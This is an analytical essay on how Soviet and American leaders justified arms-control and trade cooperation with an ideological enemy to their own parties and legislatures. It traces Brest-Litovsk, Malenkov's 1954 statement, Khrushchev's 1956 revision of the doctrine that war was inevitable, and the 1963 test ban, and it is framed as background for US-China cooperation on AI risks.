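# Peaceful coexistence, containment and détente: how Cold War rivals justified cooperating with an ideological enemy, and whether AI rivals have an equivalent

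## Why cooperation with an ideological enemy needed a justification

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, from about 1947 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The two sides competed for power and also differed in ideology, their beliefs about how people should organise a society and where history is heading. Leaders on each side regarded the other's system as illegitimate and expected, or at least hoped, that it would disappear. They still signed agreements on nuclear tests, missiles and an emergency line between the two capitals. Much of this was survival cooperation, meaning cooperation between enemies to avoid a catastrophe that would harm both.

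A leader who signed such an agreement had to explain it to people at home who saw the enemy's defeat as the point of the struggle. A government's internal justification is the set of reasons it gives its own party, legislature, allies or public, in the terms of its own creed, for cooperating with an enemy. Some of these reasons became doctrine, an official teaching that officials must repeat and apply. Under the Soviet doctrine of peaceful coexistence, socialist and capitalist states could avoid war and deal with each other while their social systems went on competing. American leaders spoke of containment and later of détente, the relaxation of tension through negotiation. Chinese and American officials who want to cooperate on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to explain themselves in a similar way, and there is a long record of how Cold War rivals did it.

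| Date | Event or agreement |
|---|---|
| November 1917 | Lenin's Bolsheviks, the later Communist Party, seize power in Russia |
| March 1918 | Treaty of Brest-Litovsk: Soviet Russia gives up territory for peace with Germany |
| November 1933 | The United States recognises the Soviet Union |
| June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union, which becomes an ally of Britain and then of the United States |
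| 1947 | The United States turns to containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion without war, which the diplomat George Kennan had argued for |
| 1949 | Western states found the NATO alliance; the Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb; communists win the Chinese civil war |
| 1954 | China and India adopt the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence |
| February 1956 | The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declares that war with the capitalist states is no longer inevitable |
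| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1963 | Hotline agreement: a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty: no nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water |
| July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty: states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them |
| February 1972 | President Richard Nixon visits Beijing |
| May 1972 | SALT I: limits on long-range missile launchers and on missile defences |
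| August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act: 35 states accept Europe's frontiers and make commitments on human rights |
| December 1979 | Soviet troops invade Afghanistan, and détente breaks down |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty: both powers agree to destroy their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

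### Two creeds and the charge of betrayal

Marxists hold that class struggle, the conflict between workers and owners, drives history and will end capitalism. They expect capitalist economies to suffer repeated crises while the workers grow in number and organisation, until the workers take both the factories and the state from the owners. Lenin extended this into a theory of international politics. He argued that in its last stage, imperialism, capitalism had divided the world among a few great powers, which would fight over the division. Marxism-Leninism, the official ideology of the Soviet Union, combined the two theories. Its believers therefore saw the American government as the instrument of an owning class, and saw class struggle between states as well as inside them. They could accept peace with such a government as a useful pause, but hardly as a settlement, because they believed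 one of the two systems was bound to fall.

American anti-communists took these beliefs at face value and drew the opposite conclusion. In 1920 Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby said the United States would not deal with the Bolsheviks because they believed their survival depended on revolutions in every other great nation, and would use diplomacy, among other means, to bring those revolutions about. After 1945, with Soviet armies in Eastern Europe, anti-communists also argued that Soviet power would spread wherever it met no resistance, and that Soviet leaders would honour a treaty only as long as it served them. Many Americans also objected on religious grounds to a state that was officially atheist and imprisoned clergy. On these premises, an agreement with Moscow would bind only the side that kept its word, and would make a tyranny look respectable.

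Within months of taking power, the Bolsheviks were arguing over whether a deal with an ideological enemy was a betrayal. In March 1918, unable to stop the German army, they signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk and gave up Poland, Ukraine and most of the Baltic lands. The Left Communists, a faction of the party, thought any such bargain with an imperialist power was inexcusable on principle. The Congress of Soviets ratified the treaty by 784 votes to 261, with 115 abstentions, according to the introduction to *The Left Communists' Theses on the Current Situation* (1918), the protest the defeated minority then wrote.

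Two years later, in *Left-Wing Communism*, Lenin answered the charge by describing a hold-up. Armed bandits stop your car, and you hand over your money, passport, revolver and car in exchange for your life. No sane person would call you the bandits' accomplice, even if they use the revolver for further robberies. But Lenin did not want to excuse every compromise. British trade union leaders were already saying that if the Bolsheviks could compromise, so could they. He therefore distinguished between a man who gives up his gun to limit the harm and help bring the bandits to justice and one who does it for a share of the loot. To show that his party was like the first man, he pointed out that it had opposed the war since 1914, overthrown its own ruling class, and signed only after offering peace to all nations.

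This defence is clever but awkward. The two men perform the same act and differ only in purpose, so the verdict depends on who has the standing to judge purposes. Lenin in effect vouched for his own party. He also wrote with hindsight, since Germany had collapsed in November 1918 and the Soviet government had annulled the treaty that same month. His story had foreign readers too, and an American who wanted proof that communists regarded treaties as tactics could find it in the phrase about bringing the bandits to justice.

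### The audiences

In the East, leaders had to justify cooperation first to their own party. The Bolsheviks submitted the Brest-Litovsk treaty to a party congress and then to the Congress of Soviets. Later assemblies voted as the leadership wished, but Soviet leaders still reported to them in doctrinal terms. Foreign communist parties were harder to persuade, because they regarded Moscow as the centre of a world movement and could accuse it of deserting them, as the Chinese party did after Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba.

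In December 1962, Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, heard Khrushchev answer that accusation in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. Cousins (1971), in *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John*, recalled him protesting that the Chinese were presenting a sober decision to avert nuclear war as a repudiation of Marxism-Leninism. Khrushchev said that Marx and Lenin had not been adventurers and that nobody could build socialism on radioactive ruins. He also had critics at home. In another recollection by Cousins, Khrushchev said he had asked his military advisers during the Cuban missile crisis whether they could promise that standing firm would not kill five hundred million people. They looked at him as though he were mad or, worse, a traitor. Cousins campaigned for better relations and liked Khrushchev, so his portrait probably flatters him,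 but the speech was public and shows which accusation Khrushchev thought he had to answer.

An American president needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and senators could be swayed by the military chiefs, the weapons scientists and the voters. He also had to reassure allies. Time's *Cold War*, a report on the Moscow test ban talks of 1963, describes the West German government as thoroughly alarmed that a test ban combined with a non-aggression formula might raise East Germany's standing and weaken hopes of reunification. President John F. Kennedy responded by restating the American pledge on reunification and pointing out that governments that do not recognise each other still sign treaties.

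The churches faced a similar difficulty. Pope John XXIII appealed for restraint during the Cuban crisis, and the Soviet press made much of it. Cousins then went to Moscow as a private messenger for the Vatican. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records that, on his return, Cousins told Secretary of State Dean Rusk the Vatican had instructed him to say it was a great mistake to read the Pope's words as a move away from the West. The mission was kept secret as a precaution against the reaction of the faithful. According to Cousins, a Vatican official warned him that all sides would probably have to repudiate it if the story came out.

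### Two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave this predicament its standard description, the "two-level game," in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). A leader negotiates at one table with a foreign government and, at another, with domestic party figures, legislators, agencies and interest groups. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement with each other (Level I), which their constituents at home then accept or reject (Level II). Putnam calls this second step ratification, and he includes any formal or informal process that must approve the agreement before it takes effect. The process need not be democratic; one of his examples is the special say that Japan's military had over the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

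Putnam's central concept is the win-set, all the possible agreements that a home constituency would approve in a yes-or-no vote. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets make an overlap more likely. But a larger win-set also weakens a negotiator, because a leader who could get almost anything approved at home has no excuse for refusing a concession, while one with a stubborn legislature can say that it would reject the deal. Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by cheating, from involuntary defection, in which it signs in good faith but then fails to win approval at home. The risk of involuntary defection gives each side a stake in how well the other's justification is received at home.

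Putnam based the scheme mainly on an economic summit among friendly states, the Bonn meeting of 1978, but it also fits the Limited Test Ban Treaty well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first tried to ban all nuclear tests. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year. The Kennedy administration came down to 8 or 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. These were negotiating positions, so they are only a rough guide to what either home audience would have accepted. The two sides never agreed on a number, and by July 1963 Khrushchev was refusing even one inspection on the grounds that it would allow spying.

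The solution was to leave underground tests out of the ban, so that it would need no inspectors. Once Khrushchev had proposed such a treaty, negotiators finished it in ten days, as Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Kennedy still needed support at home. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had argued that only energetic testing in all environments could keep the country ahead. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' testimony against a treaty would have doomed it in the Senate. Kennedy won their grudging support by promising vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories, and he also campaigned for public backing. On 24 September the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than the two thirds he needed.

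Winning that majority took a concession to the Chiefs as well as argument. The concession gave up a good part of what a test ban might have achieved, since weapons development moved underground. A leader also does not have to win over every audience. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate the Chinese, whom he had little prospect of persuading.

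Soviet leaders also had to satisfy people at home, though outsiders saw this less clearly. In the memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, a Soviet official named Zhukov told Cousins that Khrushchev "has to have some results for his policy", or the Soviet attitude would change. He called this a political fact of life, not a threat. He also wanted the Americans to help Khrushchev "save face" on Berlin, a phrase so frank that Rusk asked Cousins whether Zhukov had really used it. Khrushchev may really have been under pressure at home, but saying so was also good bargaining. A British diplomat quoted by Putnam called pleading domestic trouble the natural opening to a tough negotiation. A foreign government cannot easily tell whether such pressure is real or a bargaining tactic.

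### The four questions

Putnam observes that constituents' views may change while the talks go on. An internal justification is an attempt to bring that change about, and so to enlarge the win-set without altering the treaty. Each of the justifications examined below, whether Soviet, Western or Chinese, and whether about missiles or AI, faces the same four questions:

1. What danger is shared?
2. What stays contested?
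3. Why is cooperation not defeat?
4. On whose authority does the speaker say so?

In an invented case, the ruling party of Arvia teaches that the system of its neighbour, Borland, must one day fall, and Borland's leaders think the same of Arvia's. Each army has a laboratory that grows a lethal virus. The two governments draft a treaty to close both laboratories and to warn each other at once of any leak. At Arvia's party congress, a delegate asks why the party is helping a government whose system it says must fall.

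If the leader replies only that the treaty is sensible, the delegate can retort that people say the same of every surrender. So the leader explains that a leak in either country would kill the citizens of both within weeks, which means the treaty is not a favour to Borland. He says the party has not given up the struggle, because the treaty does not touch the disputed province, the radio broadcasts or the money for strikers across the border. Borland must close its laboratory on the same day as Arvia, and Arvia expects to win by the example of its schools and factories, which an epidemic would empty. He adds that the party's founder once signed a truce with the old monarchy, and that the general staff has read and approved the text, so he is not speaking for himself alone. A delegate who rejects even one of these replies still has a respectable reason to vote no.

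Borland's president can describe the virus in the same words, but she has to persuade an elected assembly, and she has no founder whose truces would settle the argument. She will appeal to generals and bishops, and she will say that free societies outlast unfree ones. The two sides will defend the same treaty with contradictory claims about who will win.

Kennedy's television address on the test ban, the day after the negotiators finished, followed much the same lines. As Kimball and Boese note, he began by saying that the treaty would not end conflict, war or communism. He then said it would reduce the dangers of radioactive fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons, and called it "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race". He could rely on the authority of his office and, soon afterwards, on that of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

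Lenin's hold-up story works less well as a justification. It explains why giving way was not treason and leaves the quarrel with the bandits unresolved, but it contains no shared danger, because only the bandits were armed. A Soviet leader who wanted to defend a lasting arrangement with the capitalist powers, rather than a forced and temporary one, needed to point to a threat that both sides faced.

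## How nuclear weapons changed Soviet doctrine on war

Lenin had no such threat to point to, and he expected war with the capitalist powers and expected socialism to survive it. Lenin (1919), in *Report Of The Central Committee*, told the Eighth Party Congress that the Soviet Republic could not exist for long beside imperialist states. One or the other had to triumph, and before that there would be "a series of frightful collisions between the Soviet Republic and the bourgeois states". He was defending the new Red Army against the German socialist Karl Kautsky's taunt that the Bolsheviks had introduced militarism instead of socialism. In the same speech he defended the Brest-Litovsk treaty and his government's consent to a conference with its civil war enemies on terms he called extremely harsh. He saw no contradiction, because in his view the party made agreements when it was weak and the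 collisions would come anyway.

In April 1922 the Soviet foreign commissar, Georgy Chicherin, presented a milder view to the capitalist governments at an economic conference in Genoa. He said that his delegation kept to its communist principles, but that the old and new social orders existed side by side in the present period of history and had to cooperate economically for Europe to recover. Soviet Russia was coming out of civil war and famine and needed trade and credit. Soviet writers later treated the speech as an early statement of peaceful coexistence, although Chicherin had spoken only of a period and had not said how it would end.

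Thirty years later Stalin still taught that war was inevitable, but he now meant war among the capitalist countries. In a 1952 passage quoted in GlobalSecurity's *Malenkov*, he saw no guarantee that Germany and Japan would not try to break out of American bondage. Some communists had begun to call Lenin's thesis obsolete, arguing that popular forces opposed to war had grown powerful. Stalin told them they were wrong, and that war would remain inevitable until imperialism was destroyed.

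*The Communist Doctrine of the Inevitability of War* (1963) emphasizes the difference between Lenin's 1919 forecast of "frightful collisions" and Stalin's thesis that wars among capitalist powers were inevitable. Lenin's forecast concerned capitalist attacks on the Soviet state. It did not follow from his theory of imperialism, which covered only wars among the capitalist powers. The American analyst H. S. Dinerstein, however, took Stalin to mean that the Soviet Union would be drawn into such wars too.

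A believer could face either prospect with some confidence, because the First World War had been followed by the Russian revolution, and the Second by communist rule in Eastern Europe and China. Time's *Russia* records Molotov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues, promising that another world war would "sweep away imperialism from the world". In the same speech he dismissed the hydrogen bomb as nonexistent.

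### Malenkov's sentence

Stalin died in March 1953. Georgy Malenkov became premier, Khrushchev led the party apparatus, and Molotov ran foreign policy. That August the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a device in the Pacific with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, which Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, puts at more than a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The yield was three times what American scientists had predicted, and radioactive fallout came down over 7,000 square miles of ocean and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

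News that the test had forced unplanned evacuations broke on 11 March. The next day, Malenkov told voters in a speech that a new world war fought with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". No top Soviet leader had said anything like this before. In a speech the same day, Anastas Mikoyan, another member of the leadership, kept to the usual line that Soviet atomic weapons served to deter aggressors. In its report *The Cold War*, Time remarked that Malenkov's statement was news to the Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that a new war would destroy only the capitalist system.

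Soviet physicists were reaching the same conclusion in secret. Smirnov and Zubok (1994), in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, describe a draft article by four senior scientists in the weapons programme, including its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov. The article was framed as a rebuttal of President Eisenhower's proposal for an international pool of nuclear material for peaceful use, but the four also wrote that there was practically no defence against hydrogen bombs. They warned that wind and rain would spread radioactive debris over the whole earth, and that about a hundred such bombs would make life there impossible. They concluded that "mankind faces an enormous threat of the termination of all life on Earth", and asked for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy.

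Malenkov spoke before the four scientists had finished their draft, so the draft itself cannot have persuaded him. It mentions a second American test, which means they finished it in the last days of March at the earliest. Their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, sent it to Khrushchev on 1 April, with copies to Malenkov and Molotov, almost three weeks after Malenkov had spoken. Smirnov and Zubok think Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably told Malenkov the substance beforehand, which is a reasonable guess but only a guess. Malyshev wanted to publish the article under the names of well-known scientists from outside the weapons programme, but someone forbade it, presumably Khrushchev, Molotov or both.

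Malenkov abandoned this position within seven weeks. Khrushchev and Molotov criticised him sharply at a meeting of the party's Central Committee in April. On 27 April the newspaper Izvestiya published his revised view that the Soviet Union would crush an atomic aggressor with the same weapons and that the capitalist social system would collapse. The records of the April meeting were still closed when Smirnov and Zubok wrote, so historians had to infer what his colleagues told him there from their statements the following winter.

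### A history without a winner

By then the party leadership was removing Georgy Malenkov as premier. The Wilson Center's translated *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955) records Molotov calling the talk of the death of civilisation "a very dangerous theoretical error". He complained that it had spread to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and then to the Italian party leader Palmiro Togliatti, who had repeated "the same gibberish" that month. Molotov said that communists existed to overthrow capitalism and that Marx had foretold their triumph more than a hundred years earlier. He added that anyone who thought a war would finish off civilisation along with capitalism did not have his head on his shoulders.

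Molotov's fierce attack on Malenkov makes sense only because Marxists treated the fall of capitalism as a law of history, and the party used that law to demand great sacrifices from its members. War was compatible with the law. The capitalists might start a war and millions might die, but enough workers would survive to take over the ruins, and socialism would still follow. Malenkov's sentence implied that there might be no survivors. If a war could destroy both systems, socialism would arrive only if both camps avoided such a war, and that depended partly on decisions made in Washington. Molotov saw this consequence clearly. In another passage of his attack, he asked why anyone should build socialism or worry about tomorrow, and said it would be better to supply everyone with coffins now.

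The party also had practical objections to Malenkov's statement. The Central Committee's decree against him, included in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), condemned the statement as "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". The committee argued that people who expect annihilation stop resisting the governments that threaten it, which suited enemies who relied on atomic blackmail. A negotiator would recognise this worry, because a government that admits it cannot survive a war shows its opponent how effective a threat of war would be. Khrushchev said he had been afraid in 1953 that if Churchill came to Moscow for talks, Malenkov would take fright and surrender. On 8 February 1955, he gave the party group the official position that "war will not lead to the end of civilization but to the end of ...".

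Malenkov's sentence was badly incomplete as an internal justification. He had named a danger that both sides shared, but he had not explained why a party that admitted the danger was not on its way to giving in, and he had only his own authority behind him. Khrushchev complained that comrades abroad had mistaken the sentence for the Central Committee's line. Malenkov's defense, that his colleagues had seen the speech in advance, did not help him.

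It is harder to judge how far the critics believed what they were saying. The decree lists many other offences, including Malenkov's closeness to the executed police chief Lavrenti Beria, his readiness to give up on socialism in East Germany, his failures in agriculture and his enthusiasm for consumer goods. The CIA's *From the January Plenum to the July Plenum (1955)* judged that power and policy were by then inseparable. Molotov was probably sincere, since he was still talking about the "postponement" of war in 1957. Khrushchev's sincerity is doubtful, because within months of deposing Malenkov he was acting on the belief he had condemned.

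When Soviet and Western leaders met at Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower wanted the Russians to understand fallout. He told them at dinner that a country using the new weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". In private, he told Marshal Georgi Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that not even scientists knew what would follow if 200 hydrogen bombs went off in a month. The year before, Zhukov had supervised an exercise in which an aircraft dropped a real atomic bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle on the site. He asked Eisenhower to imagine the atmosphere after each side had dropped 300 or 400 bombs on the other, and said he personally favoured abolishing such weapons. Smirnov and Zubok think Zhukov must have had Khrushchev's consent to say this. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he came home encouraged, because the enemy seemed as afraid of the Soviet Union as the Soviets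 were of them.

### The Twentieth Congress

Seven months later Khrushchev changed the doctrine. In his report to the Twentieth Party Congress, on 14 February 1956, Khrushchev reminded the delegates of the Marxist-Leninist precept that wars are inevitable as long as imperialism exists. He then argued as follows:

1. Imperialism still breeds war. While capitalism survives, the monopolies will keep pushing for military adventures, so the economic basis of war remains.
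2. Economics alone does not decide whether a war breaks out. That also depends on the relative strength of classes and political forces, and on how well organised and determined the opponents of war are.
3. When Lenin's precept was worked out, imperialism covered the whole world and its opponents were weak and divided. In those conditions they could not stop a war, and the precept was "absolutely correct".
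4. The conditions have changed. There is now a camp of socialist states with the material means to prevent aggression. A large group of other countries, with many hundreds of millions of people, is working against war, and so are a strong labour movement and a peace movement inside the capitalist countries.
5. These forces can stop the imperialists from starting a war, or defeat them if they try.

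War was therefore "not fatalistically inevitable".

Khrushchev could revise Lenin's law without saying that Lenin was mistaken. Lenin had set no time limit on it, so Khrushchev treated it as a law that held only under certain conditions, and then announced that those conditions had gone. He still held that imperialism created pressure toward war, but said that war could now be prevented. A delegate brought up on Lenin could accept all five steps of the argument without feeling that Khrushchev had rejected Lenin, even though Lenin had said that the collisions were inevitable.

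Khrushchev went further and claimed Lenin as the founder of the new policy. He said peaceful coexistence had been a fundamental principle of Soviet foreign policy from the first years of Soviet power, and never a tactical move. Chicherin's speech at Genoa gives this claim some support, but Lenin called lasting coexistence inconceivable in his 1919 report.

Stalin had considered the same argument four years earlier and rejected it. Khrushchev could ignore Stalin because he and Mikoyan were dismantling his authority at this congress. *The Communist Doctrine of the Inevitability of War* points out some irony in this, since Stalin had been the orthodox Leninist on this question.

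The article also finds that Khrushchev's speech answered Lenin's claim about wars between capitalist states as if it were about wars against the Soviet Union. Soviet power might well deter an attack on the socialist camp, but it is much less clear why it would stop Germany from fighting the United States, and Khrushchev did not explain. He almost certainly knew the difference, since Stalin and an official textbook of 1954 had both recently explained it. The simplest explanation is that he was no longer much interested in wars among capitalists and wanted to be free of a teaching that committed his country to a war it might not survive.

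Khrushchev told the congress that the only choice was between peaceful coexistence and "the most destructive war in history", but none of the five steps in his argument depends on how destructive that war would be. The argument would work equally well for a socialist camp armed only with rifles, if the camp were big enough. It also does not use the word "civilization", which had done Malenkov so much political damage.

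People interpreted the new formula as they wished. Time magazine described Khrushchev as blandly dismissing one of Lenin's most insistent themes, and summed up the new line as an instruction to "coexist capitalism to death". Some Soviet officers also worried that the theme was being dismissed. In March 1957 a Colonel Fedorov complained in the army newspaper, Red Star, that propagandists dwelt on the possibility of preventing war and mentioned only in passing that it might break out. He could cite the Twentieth Congress in his support, because Khrushchev had kept the economic basis of war in his text.

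### The open letter of July 1963

The Soviet leadership eventually said publicly what Malenkov had said. In September 1960 the party journal Kommunist printed an article warning that a thermonuclear war would completely destroy the main centres of civilisation. The fullest statement came on 14 July 1963, the day before the test ban talks opened in Moscow. Pravda published an open letter to all Soviet communists from the CPSU Central Committee (1963), the leading body of the Soviet Communist Party. The letter answered the Chinese party's charges of betrayal and cowardice.

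The committee wrote that people of different classes could unite to prevent war because "the atomic bomb does not draw class distinctions" and destroys everybody within range. The monopolists are few and live among the people they exploit, so "millions of workers would be killed for every monopolist destroyed". Chinese writers had promised that the victorious peoples would build a far higher civilisation on the ruins of imperialism. The committee asked who would build it if exploiters and exploited both lay under the ruins, and whether the Chinese had consulted the workers of the capitalist countries, who would die in the war.

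The committee's argument was cleverer than Malenkov's. He had spoken of civilisation, a term that, to Marxists, left out class. The committee started from the same physical fact but counted the dead by class, which made preventing nuclear war a duty communists owed to the workers. By this reasoning, a revolutionary who recklessly risked nuclear war betrayed his class. Gorbachev later dropped the class terms and spoke of interests common to humanity, but the party was not ready for that in 1963.

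The committee could also claim doctrinal authority that Malenkov had lacked. It cited Lenin, the Soviet party congresses of 1956 and 1961, and a 1960 statement by 81 communist parties that world war could be averted even while capitalism survived in part of the world. The committee reminded the Chinese that they had signed that statement.

The committee had to explain why Moscow had accepted an American promise not to invade Cuba. The Chinese held that nobody could believe an imperialist's word. The committee replied that accepting the promise was a matter of sober calculation, not belief, and that eight months had passed without an invasion. It even acknowledged that Kennedy's government had shown "a certain reasonableness". This was a considerable concession, because a bargain over missiles required the imperialists to be sensible as well as afraid, and the earlier doctrine had required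 only fear.

In the letter, the committee still kept the old guarantee that if "imperialist madmen" started a war, the peoples would sweep capitalism away and bury it. It also wrote that the 1956 finding that war was avoidable rested on "the vast might of world socialism". Yet it argued too that war had to be avoided because the bomb would kill both sides. The committee used whichever argument suited the point at hand and did not try to reconcile them.

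### Strength or shared vulnerability

The two arguments have different consequences. If Soviet strength keeps the peace, then more strength makes the peace safer, the danger comes entirely from the other side, and a treaty limiting weapons needs another justification. If peace holds because neither side could survive a war, then Soviet leaders have as much reason for restraint as American ones, and beyond a certain point more bombs don't make the peace any safer.

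The order of events suggests that vulnerability changed the leaders' minds. Most of what Khrushchev listed in 1956 was already in place when Stalin dismissed the argument in 1952. China had been communist since 1949, the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, and the peace movement was well known, since it was what Stalin was dismissing. Two large changes followed in the next four years: Stalin died, and both powers tested hydrogen bombs. Stalin's death allowed his successors to say new things, but it does not explain why Malenkov made this particular claim eleven days after the American test.

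Earlier atomic bombs had not changed the doctrine. According to Holloway, in the first years after 1945 neither American nor Soviet planners thought these bombs could win a world war by themselves. An American military committee reported in 1949 that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders could still believe their side would survive a world war, until the hydrogen bomb made that very hard to believe.

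Khrushchev took the same position in private. In April 1956, two months after the congress, he told the American official Harold Stassen that nearly everyone knew war was unacceptable and that "coexistence was elementary". Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s this had become common knowledge in the technical sense, meaning that each leader knew it, knew that the others knew it, and knew that they knew he did. As Malenkov's critics said, fear on only one side would have invited blackmail, but once each side knew that the other was afraid too, the fear became a basis for coexistence. Khrushchev also continued to listen to the physicists. In 1958 he personally approved articles by Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, who estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere might eventually lead to 10,000 victims.

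But Soviet strength was more than a cover story, because both sides were vulnerable only because the Soviet Union could strike back. In early 1953, before the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb, Eisenhower was still telling his advisers that the taboo on using atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Khrushchev also believed in strength and used it. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, Moscow reminded Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach them, and Mikoyan later boasted to the Central Committee that the warning had decided the fate of Egypt. Smirnov and Zubok link this success to the later gambles over Berlin and Cuba.

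Soviet leaders most likely forbade war because their country was vulnerable, and cited its strength because that was a reason they could give the party. This was convenient, but a party official who took the 1956 speech at its word would have learned that frightening the imperialists kept the peace, with no warning that this could go too far. The party also had to explain what would finish capitalism off if war no longer would, a question the new doctrine left open.

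## The Soviet formula of peace between states and class struggle elsewhere

Khrushchev argued that capitalism would meet its end by losing a peaceful competition. He explained this to American readers in *Foreign Affairs* in September 1959, shortly before his first visit to the United States. You may dislike your neighbour, he wrote in *On peaceful coexistence* (1959), but if neither of you will move to another town, you have to find a way to get on. He argued that states could not expect an unwelcome neighbour to leave for Mars or Venus, and that the alternative to getting on was war.

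Khrushchev defined peaceful coexistence as giving up war as a means of settling disputes. States also had to respect each other's territory and sovereignty, stay out of each other's internal affairs, and deal with each other as equals for mutual benefit. The list closely resembles the Five Principles that China and India had adopted in 1954. Many Americans distrusted it because a communist could accept every item and still work for the end of capitalism. In August 1959, Vice President Richard Nixon questioned on Soviet radio and television how coexistence fit with factory posters urging workers to produce more and so speed the victory of communism. Khrushchev replied that people who argued like this were confusing ideological struggle with relations between states.

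The formula depended on separating relations between states from the class struggle. Governments would trade and sign treaties while the struggle continued in ideas, in economic output, and inside the capitalist countries and their colonies, where communists would keep supporting revolution.

Khrushchev described the same policy more bluntly to his own side on 6 January 1961, when he spoke in Moscow to the staff of the party's main schools and institutes (published in English as Khrushchov's *For New Victories for the World Communist Movement*, 1963). Peaceful coexistence, he told them, was in its social content "a form of intense economic, political and ideological struggle" against imperialism. He said it strengthened the socialist states, made work easier for communist parties in the West, and helped the colonies break free. He had told the Americans that communism would win through historical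 laws, without interference from Moscow, but he told the party staff that coexistence itself would help bring about the victory.

He also told them why the victory did not require a war. He said that both world wars had deepened capitalism's crisis, but that it would be "absolutely wrong" to conclude that a third was necessary, because revolutions grew mainly out of class struggle and capitalism's own contradictions. In support he cited the *Statement by 81 Marxist-Leninist Parties* (1960), in which the world's communist parties had agreed that capitalism was entering a new stage of crisis without a world war.

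Soviet leaders then wrote the formula into their most authoritative documents. In the Party Programme of October 1961, they called peaceful coexistence "a specific form of class struggle" between socialism and capitalism. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev as party leader in 1964, restated the formula at the party congress of February 1976, at the height of détente. He said that détente concerned relations between states and did not abolish or alter the laws of class struggle, and he openly valued it for creating better conditions in which to build communism. Article 28 of the new Soviet constitution, adopted a year later, listed support for peoples fighting for national liberation and the peaceful coexistence of states with different social systems in one sentence as foreign policy aims, but did not specify which should give way if they conflicted.

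### A test ban and a grain purchase

A ban on nuclear tests was the easiest agreement to justify under the formula because it restricted governments without limiting struggles over ideology, the economy or colonies. Khrushchev had already called it one of the problems most open to solution, and a first step towards disarmament, in his Foreign Affairs article.

In January 1961 Khrushchev told the party that workers could join with other classes to prevent war, a claim the Central Committee repeated in its open letter of 1963. He quoted Lenin's advice to seek contact with bourgeois circles that leaned towards pacifism, even "of the palest hue". He also called disarmament an active fight against imperialism, because it would reduce the enemy's capacity for war. Anyone defending a test ban inside the party could therefore present it either as an interest shared with sensible capitalists or as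 a way to weaken the other capitalists.

The formula permitted a test ban but did not require one. In September 1961 the Soviet Union ended a testing pause of almost three years, and on 30 October its air force dropped the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The next day the party congress adopted the new Programme, with its chapter on peaceful coexistence. Delegates did not have to see the test and the chapter as contradictory, because the party had taught since 1956 that Soviet strength kept the peace.

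Buying American grain was just as easy to defend in principle, because it did not imply approval of the American system. Khrushchev had written that trade was the only good basis for better relations and that ideological differences should not stand in its way. He also had a precedent from Lenin's time, when Western governments began trading with the new Soviet state in the early 1920s despite sharp disagreement.

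But in the same article he had insisted that Soviet economic plans relied wholly on the country's own resources and would go ahead whether or not the West traded. Four years later the harvest failed. The Soviet government bought wheat from Canada and then sought it from the United States, where Kennedy approved sales in October 1963. In 1972 Soviet buyers took about a quarter of the American wheat crop, and in 1975 the Soviet government signed an agreement to buy at least six million tons of American grain a year. A party lecturer could easily explain why a socialist state might buy food from capitalists, but it was much harder to explain why it needed to, because the party had told its members that the contest between the systems would be decided by which of them gave people a better life.

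### Jamming Western radio

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union jammed the Voice of America, the BBC and Radio Liberty, an American-funded station aimed at Soviet citizens. Although the formula called for open ideological struggle, Soviet officials treated these broadcasts as interference in Soviet internal affairs, which coexistence forbade.

Khrushchev's 1959 article defines interference broadly enough to cover this. It rules out interfering in another country to change its system of government or way of life "or for any other motives". Khrushchev was indignant that the American Congress had just passed a resolution calling for the liberation of Eastern Europe and several Soviet republics. He asked how members of Congress would like it if the Mexican parliament demanded that Texas, Arizona and California be freed from American slavery.

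The question is fair, but Khrushchev did not apply the same test to his own party. In 1961 he told party staff that coexistence made it easier for communists in capitalist countries to work toward changing those countries' systems of government. By his reasoning, an American broadcast to Soviet workers breached sovereignty, while Radio Moscow's broadcasts to American workers, which the United States did not jam, were part of the struggle of ideas.

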